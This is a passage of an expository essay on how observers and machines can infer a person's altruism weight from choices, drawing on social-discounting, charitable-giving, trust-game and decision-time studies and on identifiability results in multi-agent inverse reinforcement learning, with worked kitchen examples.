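N is the other person's place on a list that runs from 1, the closest, to 100, a stranger. V₀ is the value before any discount for distance, and k sets how steeply generosity falls with distance. An invented respondent with V₀ = $75 and k = 0.05 would give up about $71 for the person closest to her, $37.50 for the twentieth and $12.50 for the hundredth. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, dividing these amounts by $75 gives λ = 0.95, 0.50 and 0.17. She would seem nearly selfless to someone who saw her only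 with her family, and rather selfish to a stranger.

Sharp and colleagues (2011) treat V₀ as the value a person places on her own welfare, so λ = 1 / (1 + kN). With k positive, λ cannot go above 1 or below 0, so this version cannot represent self-sacrifice or hostility. Yet in *Social discounting of pain*, participants allocating pain between themselves and the person closest to them chose the other person to receive it only 40% of the time. They took more severe pain themselves to spare that person milder pain, which implies a weight above 1. The proportion was 50% for the fifth person on the list, meaning equal concern, and 57% for the forty-fifth.

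Evolutionary psychologists, including John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, call the weight a person puts on one particular individual a welfare trade-off ratio. They measure it by finding where someone switches between taking money and letting the other person have it. If someone gives up $30 so that a friend gets $75, but won't give up $40 for the same result, their ratio for that friend lies between 0.40 and 0.53. The ratio is the same quantity as λ, except that a person has a separate one for each person they know, and it can be negative for an enemy.

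People may differ most in how they treat those they are not close to. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* reports that six groups of exceptional real-world altruists value distant people's welfare more than ordinary people do. How someone treats her close friends may therefore be a poor predictor of how she will treat strangers.

### Social pressure

Some people give because refusing is unpleasant. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested for this by giving people a chance to avoid being asked. In 2008 their fund-raisers visited 7,668 households near Chicago, collecting for a local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. According to the trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, 3,166 households had no warning, 3,432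 had a flyer left on their door the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and 1,070 had a flyer with a "do not disturb" box to tick.

Warning of a visit should lead people who enjoy giving to stay at home and people who give only under pressure to avoid the fund-raiser. Without warning, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that figure by 9%, and the flyer with a box to tick to decline the visit reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because some willing donors stayed in while some unwilling ones went out. With the tick box, the share of households giving to the hospital fell by 28%, from 7%, and the share giving to the other charity fell by 40%, from 5%. Almost all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household in the whole study donated by post or online, so hardly anyone avoided the fund-raiser and then gave another way.

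DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted a model in which a donor's utility is the money she has left to spend, plus the value she gets from giving, minus the discomfort of social pressure, which grows the further her gift falls below a respectable amount. They estimate that refusing outright feels as bad as losing about $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity, and that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter. Suppose that $10 counts as respectable and that each dollar given up to that amount removes 37.5 cents' worth of discomfort. A woman who values giving the first dollar at 70 cents would keep it if nobody asked, but on the doorstep giving it is worth $1.075 to her, so she gives it. With enough pressure, even someone who dislikes the charity would give, and an observer who ignored the pressure would conclude that she likes it.

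The results apply to donations that a stranger at the door can prompt beyond what people already give. DellaVigna and colleagues warn that households may support other causes for better reasons. Still, the design suggests a useful test for a machine. If a cook helps a colleague whenever the colleague asks, but takes a longer route through the kitchen to avoid him, the cook is more likely to be acting from social pressure than from concern.

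### Returned favours

Someone who helps a person who has just helped her may be returning a favour. Researchers usually study this with the trust game, in which one player may send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it and the recipient decides how much to send back. The recipient might send money back to reciprocate, or might be generous enough to have shared it wherever it came from. In 2004 the economist James Cox separated the two by giving other participants the same amounts of money when no other player had chosen to send it. These participants gave less, so part of what people return in a trust game is a response to the other player's decision.

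Reciprocity and generosity tend to go together. Chierchia and colleagues extracted two scores from a dozen measures, and returns in the trust game and giving in the dictator game both contributed to the same one, a cooperation score. But the two scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in behaviour in either game, so behaviour in one is a weak guide to behaviour in the other.

An algorithm therefore needs a record of earlier interactions. A driver may open a gap for a van because its driver let her in a minute earlier, or close a gap in retaliation. If the record starts too late, she appears altruistic or hostile towards the other driver even though she has no settled attitude to them. When two people will meet again, even a selfish person has reason to return favours, because doing so encourages more.

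### Mistakes

Some generous choices may be accidental. In *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015) had 51 men make 180 choices each in a brain scanner. Each choice was between $50 each for the man and an anonymous partner, and a proposed pair of payments that would give one of them more than $50 and the other less. The men had four seconds to decide, and they chose generously 21% of the time.

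In the model, evidence builds up moment by moment until it reaches a threshold for accepting or rejecting. Each moment adds

w(self) × (own payment − 50) + w(other) × (partner's payment − 50) + random noise

The average weights were 0.006 for oneself and 0.001 for the partner, which corresponds to a λ of very roughly 0.17. With these weights, a proposal of $70 for the man himself and $20 for his partner adds 20 × 0.006 − 30 × 0.001 = 0.09 at each moment, so he should accept. If noise carries him to the threshold for rejecting first, he gives up $20 and saves his partner $30, which looks generous but is a mistake by his own weights.

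By this estimate, 49% of the generous choices were mistakes, compared with 10% of the selfish ones. The selfish choice is usually the best one for a man who cares mostly about himself, so most of his mistakes are generous choices. A lower threshold makes decisions faster and mistakes more frequent, so a rushed person can become more generous without caring more about others.

Hutcherson and colleagues looked for signs of regret in how the men responded when the computer reversed their choices, which it did at random 40% of the time. If generous choices were often mistakes, the men should have been relieved to see them undone. A brain region that responds to the value of outcomes showed a more positive response to reversals of generous choices than of selfish ones, and the difference was larger in men whose generosity the model attributed more to error (a correlation of 0.43).

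This is suggestive, but the 49% figure depends on what counts as a man's real preference. The model gives each man fixed weights and predicted choices less well when a proposal required him to make a sacrifice. A version with different weights for being ahead and behind fitted those choices better. Some choices classed as mistakes under the simpler model may therefore have been made deliberately by men who dislike inequality.

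Researchers who study public goods games point out a related inconsistency in an article for PsyPost. Behavioural economists readily accept that people make mistakes when choosing for themselves, but when a costly choice helps someone else, many assume the person meant to help.

### Three ways to model the same behaviour

Suppose Anna, a cook, has 20 chances to help a colleague. Helping takes 2 points of effort and saves the colleague 4. In the morning she works with Ben and helps him 9 times out of 10. At lunch she argues with the manager. In the afternoon she works with Carla and helps her 3 times out of 10.

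Under the noisy-rational rule with β = 1, the log-odds that Anna helps are −2 + 4λ. An observer can convert her rate of helping into a weight using λ = (2 + log-odds) / 4, but must first decide how to interpret the difference between morning and afternoon.

| How the observer treats the difference | Estimated λ | Chance that Anna helps Carla when calm |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one fixed weight | 0.60 | 60% |
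| A hidden mood that changes over time | 1.05 when calm, 0.29 when angry | 90% |
| A separate weight for each partner | 1.05 for Ben, 0.29 for Carla | 30% |

With a single fixed weight, the observer pools all 20 choices and attributes the run of refusals to chance. This method is simple, needs little data and works well if the disturbances are brief and cancel out, but here they don't cancel out. The best pair of weights makes the record about 60 times as probable as the best single weight does, although some of that advantage comes from having an extra number to adjust.

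A hidden-state model assumes that Anna moves between a few moods that the observer can't see, each with its own weight and some probability of changing to another. Algorithms can estimate the moods from runs of similar choices, and researchers have used this approach to model players who switch between cooperating and defecting.

The third option is to estimate a weight for each partner. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* estimates separate weights for six types of partner, who differ in need and in how deserving they seem. The model has 27 numbers to estimate for each participant, including a few that stay constant. The social-distance formula needs only V₀ and k once the observer knows how close each partner is, but it cannot represent a grudge against a close relative.

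The mood and partner models fit Anna's record equally well and make opposite predictions about Carla. To choose between them, the observer needs to see Anna with Carla on a calm day or with Ben on a bad one. More mornings with Ben and more angry afternoons with Carla would not help.

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent gives every partner the same weight, though they note that this could be relaxed. They also assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which they consider reasonable among people who are familiar with each other. These assumptions are in tension, because people who know each other well are the most likely to care more about some partners than others.

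### Feelings as a source of altruism

Calling empathy a disturbance assumes that a person's real preference is whatever remains without it. The psychologist Daniel Batson holds nearly the opposite view, known as the empathy-altruism hypothesis, that feeling empathy for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. If he is right, an algorithm that filters out empathy also removes the altruism it is meant to infer.

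The main rival explanation to altruism is that people help to stop feeling upset. Batson and colleagues tested this in 1981 with 44 women who watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Of those who believed Elaine was unlike them, 18% offered when they were free to leave, and 64% when they would otherwise have to keep watching. Of those who believed she was like them, which was meant to arouse empathy, 91% and 82% offered. Most women in the empathy condition therefore offered to help even when they could have ended their own discomfort by leaving. Each group had only 11 women, but Klimecki and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Once they accounted for participants' empathy, how bad participants felt did not help predict giving.

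Empathy may also depend on already caring about the other person. *The effect of conversation on altruism* describes valuing another person's welfare as a precondition for empathy, and notes that people may enjoy the suffering of someone they dislike. If so, a strong empathic response to Carla's trouble is evidence that Anna cares about her, and a machine should use the response to estimate λ rather than subtract it.

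The case for treating affection as a preference is even stronger. A woman who would give up $71 for her sister and $12.50 for a stranger would probably say the same next year, and would not think she had treated either of them wrongly. Averaging the two gives a λ that describes her attitude to neither of them. Affection does limit generalisation, though, because a weight learned from how she treats her sister is wrong for a stranger.

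In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen instead divided concern for others into sympathy and commitment. Your concern is sympathy if knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen regarded acting on sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because the sympathiser's own welfare is at stake. Batson would reply that feeling better afterwards can be a by-product of helping rather than its purpose.

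The formula own reward + λ × other's reward suits sympathy fairly well, since the other person's gain makes the sympathiser better off. It can also reproduce choices made from commitment, but then it misrepresents the person's welfare. Suppose Anna covers Ben's shift because she thinks it is her duty. Under the formula, a share of Ben's relief counts as a benefit to her, so a machine that relied on it might infer that such shifts make her happy and keep arranging them for her.

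### What behaviour alone cannot settle

More data would not remove these disagreements. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that an observer knows her complete policy, and ask which combinations of planner and reward function would produce it.

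Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. Anna's helpfulness could thus come from a competent planner and real concern for Ben, or from a planner that runs on habit and a reward function that is zero everywhere. She could also hate Ben and be consistently wrong about what harms him.

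Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the last two explanations, which most people would reject as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, the habit explanation is among the simplest, because it requires little more than the policy itself. A sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that Anna wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and always picks the option she considers worst. Her behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer. A realistic account is probably longer than the habit explanation, because it has to specify which biases she has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last comparison but do not prove it, and all of these comparisons assume a reasonable programming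 language.

The result differs from the older problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where several reward functions explain the same behaviour by a rational agent. Observing the agent in enough different environments can largely resolve that ambiguity, but not this one, because the planner can be wrong in every environment.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these "normative assumptions" don't come from observation alone. The noisy-rational rule is one, since it simply assumes that Anna isn't consistently wrong about what harms Ben. Hutcherson and colleagues make another when they treat a man's fitted weights as his true preference and departures from them as errors.

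A claim to have found someone's underlying λ is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states what they treated as preference and what as interference. "Anna's λ is 1.05" might mean her weight when calm, towards Ben, with no debt to repay and on the assumption that her slips are random. Other evidence, such as the men's brain responses to reversed choices or the householders' efforts to avoid a fund-raiser, can make such assumptions more credible, though each kind needs an assumption of its own, such as that people avoid what they dislike. Asking Anna which of her choices she stands by is also useful, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

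How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. To predict whether Anna will help Carla this afternoon, it needs the weight Anna gives Carla's welfare when she is angry, whether anger reveals her preference or distorts it. To act on Anna's behalf, it needs a judgement about whether her angry or her calm choices better reflect what she wants. Its designers have to make that judgement or let Anna make it.

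## Inferring the weight from a series of choices

Suppose an observer assumes that a woman has one fixed λ, that her mistakes are random, and that she cares only about the payoffs on offer. The observer can then estimate λ by listing candidate values and applying Bayes' rule after each choice, using the posterior from one choice as the prior for the next.

Suppose she either is selfish (λ = 0) or values a stranger's payoff as much as her own (λ = 1), with a 50% probability of each. She can leave things as they are or accept an offer that takes 2 points from her and gives the stranger 4. Accepting is worth −2 to her if she is selfish and −2 + 4 = 2 if she values both payoffs equally. With β = 1, the noisy-rational rule gives a 12% chance that she accepts in the first case and 88% in the second. If she accepts, the probability that she values both payoffs equally rises from 50% to 88%.

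Suppose the offer gives her 2 points and the stranger 4. Accepting is worth 2 to her if she is selfish and 6 if she cares equally about the stranger, so she accepts with a probability of 88% or 99.8%, respectively. If she accepts, the probability that she has equal concern rises only to 53%. A refusal would lower it to 2%, but the observer should expect one only about 6% of the time. Averaged over both answers, the first offer removes 47% of the observer's uncertainty (measured in bits) and the second removes 5%. Much everyday cooperation resembles the second offer, because it suits everyone involved.

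The procedure is the same with more candidates. In the table, she accepts the offer that costs 2 and gives 4, then refuses one that costs 3 and gives 4.

| Candidate λ | At the start | After she pays 2 to give 4 | After she refuses to pay 3 to give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 1% | 2% |
| 0 | 25% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 58% | 32% |

The order of the two choices does not affect the last column, because the observer only multiplies probabilities. The list of candidates does affect it. If the list contained only 0 and 1, the observer would assign a probability of nearly 100% to a hostile person who refused every offer being selfish, because the list would include no hostile candidate.

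### Which offers tell the most

Someone with a fixed λ should pay c points to give another person g points whenever λ is above c/g. An offer separates two candidate weights well when this ratio lies between them. To tell λ = 0.2 from λ = 0.4, the observer might see whether she pays 3 points to give 10, a ratio of 0.3. If she does, the probability of the higher weight rises from 50% to 73%. Paying 2 to give 4, a ratio of 0.5, would raise it only to 63%, because someone with either weight would usually refuse.

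Larger stakes also help. If she pays 6 to give 20, the price is still 0.3 but the probability rises to 88%. This assumes β stays the same as the stakes rise, but a real person may not become that much more consistent just because the numbers are bigger. Stanley and colleagues show the same pattern in a simulated series of nine choices. Choices with large differences in payoff narrow the range of plausible weights most, and a choice between two identical splits leaves it unchanged.

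Some motives remain inseparable whatever the offers. Suppose one person values her own payoff plus the amount by which she beats the other person:

own payoff + (own payoff − other's payoff) = 2 × own payoff − other's payoff

Someone with λ = −0.5, who likes others to do badly, can rank every pair of options in the same way as someone who loves winning. Stanley and colleagues point out that a term for comparison adds nothing to a weighted sum of payoffs unless being ahead and being behind have different effects. To separate spite from a love of winning, an observer therefore needs to assume that these effects differ, and to watch the person both when she is ahead and when she is behind.

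An experimenter can choose offers that help to infer the weight a person gives to others' interests. A machine driving on a motorway mostly has to rely on the situations that arise, and it may learn less about another driver's weight from a hundred merges in which yielding causes that driver no delay than from one in which yielding causes a two-second delay.

### How people judge each other's motives

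Psychologists developed models of this kind to explain how people infer one another's motives. In 2009 Tomer Ullman and colleagues showed people animations of simple figures moving through a maze and asked whether one figure was helping or hindering another. Their model gave a helper a reward that rose with the other figure's reward, and a hinderer a reward that fell as the other figure's rose. It then used the figures' movements to calculate whether helping or hindering was the more probable explanation. *Distinctive roles of mPFC subregions in forming impressions and guiding social interaction* cites evidence that even infants infer others' social preferences.

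Stanley and colleagues tested whether adults' predictions follow the same calculation. They had 83 people each make 160 predictions about the choices of programmed characters. One character valued both payoffs equally, one was selfish, one cared as much about making the other player lose as about gaining itself, and one tried to reduce its own payoff. The Bayesian model kept a probability for each of 441 combinations of weights on the character's own payoff and the other player's. They scored the model by the probabilities it gave to participants' predictions, with lower scores being better.

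The model scored 5,811, while a version that never updated its beliefs scored 10,684. Stanley and colleagues also tried more than 15,000 models in which other people come in only three to six types, and the best of these scored about 8,470.

The version without learning is a weak baseline. It scores worse than a model that gives every prediction a probability of 50%, which would score about 9,200 on at most 13,280 predictions. The comparison with the types is more informative, and it suggests that people think of others as more or less selfish and don't just sort them into a few kinds. Still, a model would score 5,811 by giving each participant's prediction a probability of about 65%, so much of what people predicted remains unexplained. The characters were also easier to understand than real people, because they always behaved consistently.

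### Seven numbers for each person

In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing between splits and predicting each other's choices, with about 120 responses each and eight seconds for every response. Stanley and colleagues used the results to compare 526 formulas for what a chooser wants. The best was

s × (own gain)^p + o × (other's gain)^q − a × (how far behind)^r − b × (how far ahead)^r

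Each gain is the difference from the option she turned down, so it can be negative. The weights s and o apply to her own payoff and the other person's. The weights a and b, called envy and guilt, work as they do in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The exponents p, q and r let large amounts count for more or less than in proportion to their size. An eighth number sets how consistent her choices are.

The weighted sum of two payoffs, on which λ and the SVO angle both rest, ranked 273rd out of 526, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula ranked 292nd. These rankings probably favour complicated formulas. The score includes a penalty for each number that has to be estimated, but it counts the seven numbers only once, although each of the 73 people has a separate set. Predicting choices held back from the fitting would be a fairer test. Some of the gaps are large, though. Removing the altruism term from the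 winning formula worsened its score by about 442 points, and researchers usually treat a difference of 10 as decisive.

Stanley and colleagues report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other person's. This is an average of ratios, which a few people who barely cared about the other person can raise a great deal. It covers only the 30 people whose two weights were both positive. In that group, a person's own payoff received on average 75.5% of the combined weight, a ratio of about three to one. Across all 73 people, the average weight was 0.68 on their own payoff and 0.05 on the other person's, a ratio of about fourteen to one. Depending on the calculation, λ for a typical student is therefore about 0.11, 0.33 or 0.07.

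According to Stanley and colleagues, a third of the students put a negative weight on the other person's payoff and 11% put a negative weight on their own. These shares would leave at least 40 people with two positive weights, not 30, so the share with negative or zero altruism may be closer to half. Stanley and colleagues take the result as a sign that malice towards strangers is more common than earlier studies found, which seems too strong. If someone's true weight is zero, an imprecise estimate will be negative about half the time, and the average weight here was very close to zero. A machine that treated every negative estimate as hostility would misjudge many people who are indifferent.

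Guilt was much stronger than envy (0.26 against 0.02), and 68% of the students disliked being ahead more than being behind. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed the opposite. Stanley and colleagues suggest calling this pattern in the students' choices conditional altruism, since people will help someone who has less but stop once the two are level. As a check, they compared two simple choosers without exponents, one mainly envious and one mainly guilty. The guilty one fitted the students' choices better when it also cared a lot about its own payoff and little about the other person's, as most of the students did.

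The average exponents were 0.83 for one's own gain, 1.34 for the other person's and 1.38 for inequality. So a gain of four coins for the other person counts about 6.4 times as much as a gain of one coin, while four coins for oneself count about 3.2 times as much as one. Someone with these exponents looks twice as altruistic when both stakes are four coins as when both are one. An observer who inferred her altruism from small favours would underestimate how much she would help in an emergency.

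Altruism and envy had a correlation of 0.457. People who care more about others may also mind more about having less than others, but the estimation method could produce the same pattern. If we ignore the exponents, raising o and a together has little effect on how much a chooser who is behind values the other person's payoff, so the method can overestimate both together.

The students' predictions of each other were wrong. They expected others to be less selfish than they really were, to dislike being behind and to be nearly indifferent to being ahead. They also treated others' choices as about twice as random as the estimates fitted to those choices implied, though this may partly reflect carelessness in making the predictions. Students' own altruism was almost uncorrelated with the altruism they expected from others (0.03), so they don't seem to have projected their own preferences onto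 their partners.

All of these results come from unpaid students who earned course credit. The payoffs ran from 1 to 5, so nobody could lose anything, and the data could show little benefit from formulas that treat losses differently from gains. The time limit may also have caused errors like those Hutcherson and colleagues found in their brain-scanning study.

### How much sixty choices reveal about one person

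An average over 73 people can be fairly accurate even when the individual estimates are not. To test the individual estimates, Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 people with known preferences, had each make 60 choices, and tried to recover the seven numbers from those choices.

| Number | Correlation between true and recovered values |
|---|---|
| Weight on the other's payoff (o) | 0.86 |
| Weight on own payoff (s) | 0.83 |
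| Envy (a) | 0.71 |
| Exponent on the other's gain (q) | 0.67 |
| Guilt (b) | 0.60 |
| Exponent on own gain (p) | 0.39 |
| Exponent on inequality (r) | 0.37 |

We can therefore infer a fair amount about a person's altruism from sixty choices, but very little about two of her exponents. Even 0.86 is probably optimistic for real people. The simulated choosers' altruism weights were spread evenly from −1 to 1, more than twice as widely as the students', and people are easier to rank correctly when they differ a lot. The simulated choosers also followed the winning formula exactly, whereas 37 of the 73 students were fitted better by a different formula, which measures each payoff as a gain or loss from the midpoint of 3.

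Simpler formulas are easier to estimate. In the best formula with three parameters, the correlation for the altruism weight was 0.94. But a formula without terms for envy and guilt will count a dislike of inequality as altruism or hostility, so the estimate may be precise but misleading. A machine that has seen only a few dozen choices could sensibly compromise by estimating the main weights for each person and using a larger group's average exponents.

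Stanley and colleagues want later models to use their results as starting beliefs in much this way. The accuracy of an observer's estimates then depends heavily on how firmly it holds those beliefs. They simulated 945 pairs of a chooser and an observer, with 25 choices each. Final estimates of altruism correlated with the truth at 0.79 to 0.91 among the observers with the least certain starting beliefs, but the most certain observers' estimates didn't track the truth at all. A machine that begins nearly sure that people are selfish would need a very long record of choices to learn otherwise.

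### What hesitation adds

A choice shows which option someone preferred but not how strongly they preferred it. Suppose two people, one with λ = 0.55 and the other with λ = 1.5, each give up 2 points so that someone else gets 4. Accepting is worth only 0.2 points to the first, who may well hesitate, and 4 points to the second, who should decide quickly. In models like Hutcherson and colleagues', evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and close decisions take longer because each moment adds less evidence for either side.

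An observer who knows the offers could, in principle, estimate a person's λ from how long she takes to answer, without seeing her answers. If she takes longest over offers that take 3 points from her and give 10 to someone else, she is probably close to indifferent there, so her λ is about 0.3. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, tested whether people can do something similar. Participants watched other people's decisions, and the experiment separated what they could learn from the choices from what they could learn from the response times. As the title indicates, people could infer others' social preferences from speed alone.

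Decision time might be particularly useful when someone wants to look generous. *Distinctive roles of mPFC subregions* notes that people often adjust their behaviour to what others approve of, so their choices can mislead, and observers may therefore also consider how fast they decide. A man who gives after a long pause probably preferred giving only slightly to not giving, even if he gives as much as someone who decides at once.

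A fast decision means a strong preference, but that preference may be for keeping money, so speed alone is not a sign of kindness. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* reports that selfish and prosocial choices are equally fast once the analysis accounts for how far apart the options are in value to the chooser. Its explanation for conflicting results in public goods games is that giving tends to be quick where people contribute more than half of their money on average, and slow where they contribute less.

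How quickly someone chooses also depends on how other people have been behaving. In the repeated games analysed in *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation*, people cooperated faster than they defected when those around them were cooperative, and the reverse when they were not. Someone who quickly refuses to help uncooperative people may therefore only be treating them as they treat her. A driver may also be slow to respond because she is checking her mirror or hasn't noticed the other car, so a machine would need to know when she first saw the request before it could learn much from how long she took.

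### What the dictator game leaves out

These inferences are simple because the chooser in a dictator game doesn't have to predict the other player's response or protect future dealings with them, and because the observer sees the exact payoffs of both options.

Even Stanley and colleagues' second experiment did not fully meet these conditions. The students could recognise their partners and check on the screen how likely they were to meet them again. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made many of them more cooperative. Some of the apparent spite could also have been punishment meant to change a partner's later behaviour. The fitted weights may therefore reflect some strategy as well as concern for the other person.

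In a kitchen or on a motorway, all three conditions fail. Anna may pass Ben an onion because she expects him to pass her a plate, and because they will be working together again tomorrow. The observer also doesn't know what each action is worth to her, so it has to infer what she wants for herself from the same behaviour it uses to estimate how much she cares about Ben.

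## When behaviour can reveal altruism, and when it cannot

Suppose Anna loses 1 point in effort by passing an onion across the counter, and Ben gains 3 points. If Anna's λ is 0.5, passing is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to her. If she is selfish but gets 1.5 points of enjoyment from passing things, it is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Under the noisy-rational rule with β = 1, she passes the onion 62% of the time either way. Both explanations therefore fit her behaviour with Ben equally well, however long an observer watches.

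Then Carla takes Ben's place. She is making a dessert and has no use for onions. If Anna was passing them out of concern, passing is now worth −1 to her and she does it 27% of the time. If she enjoys passing, it is still worth 0.5 and she still does it 62% of the time. An observer who starts out considering the two explanations equally likely, and then sees Anna pass Carla 3 onions in 10 chances, should raise the probability of concern to 89%.

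This calculation requires the observer to know what an onion is worth to Ben and to Carla. In practice, the observer would have to infer that from the behaviour of Ben and Carla, who may be altruistic or hostile themselves. Villin and Dimitrakakis set out to prove that changing partners can still be enough to work out everyone's rewards and λ together.

### The model

In their model, agent i belongs to a group of n agents and tries to maximise the total over time of

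R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' r)

Here r_i is agent i's intrinsic reward. Dividing by n − 1 makes λ_i the weight on the average of the others' rewards, so with three cooks a λ_i of 1 gives each of the other two a weight of one half. With two cooks, the formula is the same as Sawyer's.

If every λ is −1, the game is zero-sum. With two cooks, Anna wants r_A − r_B and Ben wants r_B − r_A, which add up to zero. In a larger group, each agent's reward enters the total once with weight 1 and n − 1 times with weight −1/(n − 1), so it cancels out. If every λ is n − 1, everyone maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, so the game is fully cooperative.

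Each r depends only on the current situation and its owner's own action, so nothing Anna does now can change what Ben gets now. Her concern for his current reward therefore adds the same amount to the value of all her options, which has no effect on her choice under the noisy-rational rule. Her λ affects her choice only through the effect of her actions on later situations. If she passes an onion, for example, it is on Ben's side of the counter in the next situation, and he can then earn his 3 points by cooking it.

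The model multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments, γ is 0.9, so 3 points one step later count as 2.7 now. If γ were 0, Anna would ignore future rewards, and we couldn't infer her λ from any amount of data.

Each r ignores the other agents' actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis don't consider this restrictive, because any interaction can become part of the situation. A dictator game, for instance, would have a second step in which the stranger receives the money.

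### What one group leaves open

Even the complete policy of a single selfish agent does not determine her rewards. Suppose Anna gets 1.8 points for picking up a tomato, loses 0.2 points for each extra step she holds it, and loses 2 points when she puts it down. With γ = 0.9, picking it up and putting it down one step later brings 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. Holding it for an extra step brings 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 × 2, which is also 0. She therefore behaves exactly like someone who doesn't care about handling tomatoes.

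Researchers call such a change to the rewards potential shaping. It gives every situation s a number φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward with

r(s, a) + γ × (expected φ of the next situation) − φ(s)

In the example, the potential φ is 2 while Anna holds a tomato and 0 otherwise. The extra terms cancel when summed over time, except for the potential of the starting situation, which Anna can no longer change. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

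Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a policy leaves open for an agent who follows the noisy-rational rule. The rewards that fit a policy π are those of the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Here v(s) is the value of a situation, meaning the total the agent can expect from then on, including a bonus for varied behaviour that makes a noisy policy the best one. An observer can choose v freely, and each choice gives a different reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. In a kitchen with 3,420 situations and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 17,100 numbers. The five action probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so the policy supplies only four independent numbers per situation and leaves 3,420 numbers undetermined overall.

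Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect give every situation the same value, which assumes that the person never looks ahead. Such a method would count all of Anna's concern for Ben as enjoyment of passing onions, because her concern can affect her choices only through what happens next.

Villin and Dimitrakakis find the same ambiguity in groups. Even if the observer knows every agent's λ, one group's behaviour determines the intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping. The paper's formula is exact for selfish agents, but it omits a correction needed when one agent cares about another. If Anna cares about Ben, reshaping his rewards also changes what she wants, so her rewards need a further correction in each situation. With or without this correction, one number per cook and situation remains undetermined.

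### Partners as environments

One remedy in the single-agent case is to watch the same person in a different environment. If Anna's reward function doesn't change, it must explain her behaviour in both kitchens, and most of the other reward functions that fit her behaviour in one kitchen will not fit it in the other. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The constant can't be recovered because adding the same amount to the reward for every action in every situation never changes a choice.

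Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this requirement into a test that researchers can compute. For each action a, let T_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one in the first environment, and T′_a the same table for the second. Write the two blocks I − γT_a and I − γT′_a side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stack these rows for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

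rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1

|S| is the number of situations, and the rank is the number of rows that give independent information. The unknowns are the values of every situation in both environments, 2|S| in all. A rank of 2|S| is impossible, because of the constant.

Villin and Dimitrakakis treat a change of partner as a change of environment. Ben partly determines what happens after Anna acts. If she leaves an onion on the counter, he may cook it at once, whereas Carla may push it aside. Anna's actions therefore have different consequences in the same kitchen, so T_a can stand for working with Ben and T′_a for working with Carla.

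With 3,420 situations, the rank must be 6,839. If Carla behaved exactly like Ben, the two halves of the matrix would be identical and the rank could be at most 3,420, so the observer would learn nothing new. A machine that works with Anna could also create the difference itself by changing how it behaves. Villin and Dimitrakakis compare their approach to a 2022 study by Kleine Büning and colleagues, in which changing one partner's policy reveals information about the other's rewards.

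Two suitable partners are enough to recover Anna's rewards up to a constant if she is selfish. Otherwise, her behaviour also depends on her partners' rewards, which may still be uncertain. With λ = 0.5, for example, an observer can add 2 points to Ben's expected reward in some situation, subtract 1 from Anna's, and explain her behaviour equally well. The observer therefore also needs to see Ben and Carla with two partners each. Three cooks working in all three possible pairs meet this requirement. For groups of any size n, n + 1 agents and three well-chosen groups are enough for everyone to appear at least twice.

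### Recovering the weight itself

So far the observer has known every altruism weight λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis's main result, Theorem 1, covers an observer who doesn't. If n + 1 agents each play in two groups, and the rank condition holds for each agent's pair of groups, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, so not knowing the weights makes the problem no harder.

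Counting equations and unknowns suggests why this is plausible. Each cook's behaviour with one partner gives 17,100 equations, one for every situation and action. With only Anna and Ben, there are 34,200 equations but 41,042 unknowns: 34,200 intrinsic rewards, 6,840 values and two altruism weights. With Anna, Ben and Carla in three pairs, there are 102,600 equations but only 71,823 unknowns, because each cook keeps the same intrinsic rewards and altruism weight λ with both partners.

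The proof assumes that the observer has Anna's λ wrong by some amount δ, then determines what other errors could offset this one so that the predicted behaviour stays the same.

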